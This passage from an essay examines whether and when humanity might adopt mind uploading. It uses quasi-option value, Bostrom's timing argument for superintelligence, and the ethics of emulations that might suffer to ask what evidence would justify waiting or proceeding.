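Economists have studied a similar problem in conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose future benefits were uncertain. If people wait, they may learn how valuable the area is and can still develop it later, whereas anything they learn after developing it comes too late to save it. Economists call the value of being able to act on new information "quasi-option value".

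The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that people could clear for farming. They know roughly what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever. Arrow and Fisher's approach adds the option of preserving it for now and deciding later.

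Universal uploading can be treated in the same way. Suppose ordinary human life is worth 10 units a century. If uploading keeps everything essential, uploaded life is worth 20 units a century, and if it doesn't, uploaded life is worth nothing. The chance of success is 60%, as in the example with ten features. Over two centuries, the average results are:

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Everyone uploads now | 0.6 × (20 + 20) = 24 |
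| Nobody ever uploads | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Everyone waits a century, learns whether uploading works, then chooses | 10 + (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 10) = 26 |

If people had to choose between uploading now and never uploading, uploading now would look better. Waiting is better than either, because people avoid disaster in the second century, though they give up some gains in the first. The quasi-option value is 2, which is how much more waiting is worth than uploading now.

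According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. If a century of research taught people nothing, they would face the same 60% gamble afterward. Taking it then would be worth 12 on average, bringing the total for the two centuries to 22, less than uploading at once. If the chance of an answer is *q*, waiting is worth 22 + 4*q*, so in this example it is the best choice only if *q* is above 50%.

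Research could probably reveal a good deal about how the brain stores memories and which chemicals an emulation needs. It is much less clear that research could show whether an emulation is conscious, or whether it is numerically the same person as the original. Anyone who thinks the answers to those questions can't be discovered can't defend a long delay by saying that we will know more later. They have to decide whether the gamble is worth taking at the present odds and, if it isn't, reject it permanently rather than postpone it.

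### Keeping humans alongside uploads

Humanity could make the choice gradually, with some people uploading while others keep their bodies and go on having children. If it later turned out that the uploads felt nothing, those who had uploaded would be dead, but humanity would survive. If uploading turned out to work, the others could upload too. Researchers would also have uploads to study, which may help them learn the answer sooner.

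Nondestructive uploading would be safer still, but it would meet only some people's reasons for uploading. Although Agar notes that it might seem to offer "the best of both worlds", it would not extend the life of the person in the original body.

Biological humans would have to be numerous and secure enough to carry on without the uploads. They would need farmland, doctors, schools and a say in how the world was run. Shiller's token communities might be too small for that.

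Agar doubts that uploads and biological humans could live together for long. He cites Fukuyama, who asked what would happen to political rights if we could breed some people "with saddles on their backs" and others with boots and spurs. The transhumanist James Hughes thinks a democracy could treat enhanced and unenhanced people as equals. Agar replies that this might work as long as the difference in power stayed moderate and fairly constant, but that uploads might gain power at an ever-increasing rate while biological humans hardly changed.

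If Agar is right, the option could disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. The biological population might lose its land, or young people might upload because they could no longer find work. Laws that protected land and income for people who stayed biological would help, but only if the uploads kept obeying them. Such protection would be easier to secure before the uploads became much more powerful.

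### What people lose by waiting

Delay also causes irreversible losses. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where acting too soon may waste money that can't be recovered, while waiting too long may cause permanent warming. With uploading, people who die before anyone knows whether it preserves what matters cannot choose it later.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the cost of delay the centre of his argument. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. He compares developing superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it didn't kill everyone, would find treatments that raised this to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, developing it increases their life expectancy as long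 as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The condition is the same as in Searle's wager, with 40 years as the life people keep and 1,400 years as the life they might gain.

Bostrom's result is about superintelligence and doesn't transfer easily to uploading. The treatments he has in mind rejuvenate the body and leave the brain in place. If medicine can do that, the daily deaths are a reason to speed up medicine rather than to replace living brains with computers. They are a strong argument for uploading only if it is the best or only way to save the people who are dying.

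His formula also counts only the interests of people alive today, and it treats humanity as a large number of separate patients. But a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, while a failed operation on humanity would leave nobody. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent". Bostrom emphasises in an introduction to the online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that a full judgement would have to include other important factors.

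When Bostrom allows for delay, he finds that the best waiting time depends on how quickly the risk falls. If safety research makes fast progress, a short wait is enough. If progress is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. The longest worthwhile delays come between these extremes. But if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all, it is best never to go ahead. Doubts about consciousness may fit either of the last two cases, depending on how likely one thinks an upload is to feel nothing.

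Caution also delays the better lives that Shiller hopes successors would have. But if a good future could last a million years, waiting a century would sacrifice only 0.01% of it. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of permanent failure by more than one in ten thousand, provided the opportunity still existed afterwards. Shiller's concern for later generations is therefore a much stronger objection to permanent refusal, which could prevent almost everything he hopes for, than to a temporary delay.

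### Minds made in the meantime

Learning more about uploading means building emulations, and some of them might suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for how researchers should treat them. BioEdge describes this as assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. Under this principle, if it would be wrong to hurt a mouse, researchers should not do the equivalent to an emulated mouse. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg suggests giving virtual mice virtual painkillers.

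Early human emulations raise harder problems. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". Researchers might have no right to switch these emulations off, and it is unclear whether researchers could store them and try to make better versions. The article also compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

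People should guard against the worse mistake, which depends on the decision they face. Someone deciding whether to upload should worry that the upload might feel nothing, because if she wrongly assumes it will be conscious, she dies. Researchers running an emulation should worry that it might feel a great deal, because they may torture it if they wrongly assume it isn't conscious.

Assuming that an emulation might be conscious does little harm if it only means giving it a virtual painkiller. It could do much more harm if a billion copies claimed votes, property and electricity that conscious people also needed. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release about Sandberg's article, lists among the unresolved questions the legal status of multiple copies and what happens if someone "kills" one version and leaves others running. A society could protect emulations from pain before deciding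 how many votes they should have.

An emulation needs other people to provide its electricity and surroundings and to keep it in existence, and someone could copy or alter it without its consent. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations depends more on how institutions are designed than on individual ethics. Rules about who may copy, pause or delete an emulation would need to be in place before the first human is emulated. Otherwise, research meant to make uploading safe could harm the people it was supposed to help.

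### What would change the answer?

A government could forbid universal uploading and artificial successors until scientists knew much more about consciousness. That might be wise, but, as Shiller warned, it would only postpone the moral question. If scientists later showed that successors would be conscious and have everything else that matters in a good life, people would still have to decide whether to let them replace humanity.

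Waiting for information is worthwhile only if some possible discovery would change what people do. Someone who would accept conscious, loving successors has a good reason to wait for evidence that designers could make them. Panickssery objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, and learning that the successors were conscious would not change that. If her preference is justified, she can reject replacement without waiting to learn what consciousness is.

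People who say "not yet" should therefore be able to say what evidence would change their answer to "yes". For uploading, it might be a successful theory of consciousness, or proof that emulations keep every ability and attachment that their families can test. If no evidence would be enough, more research won't answer their objection, because it isn't about ignorance.
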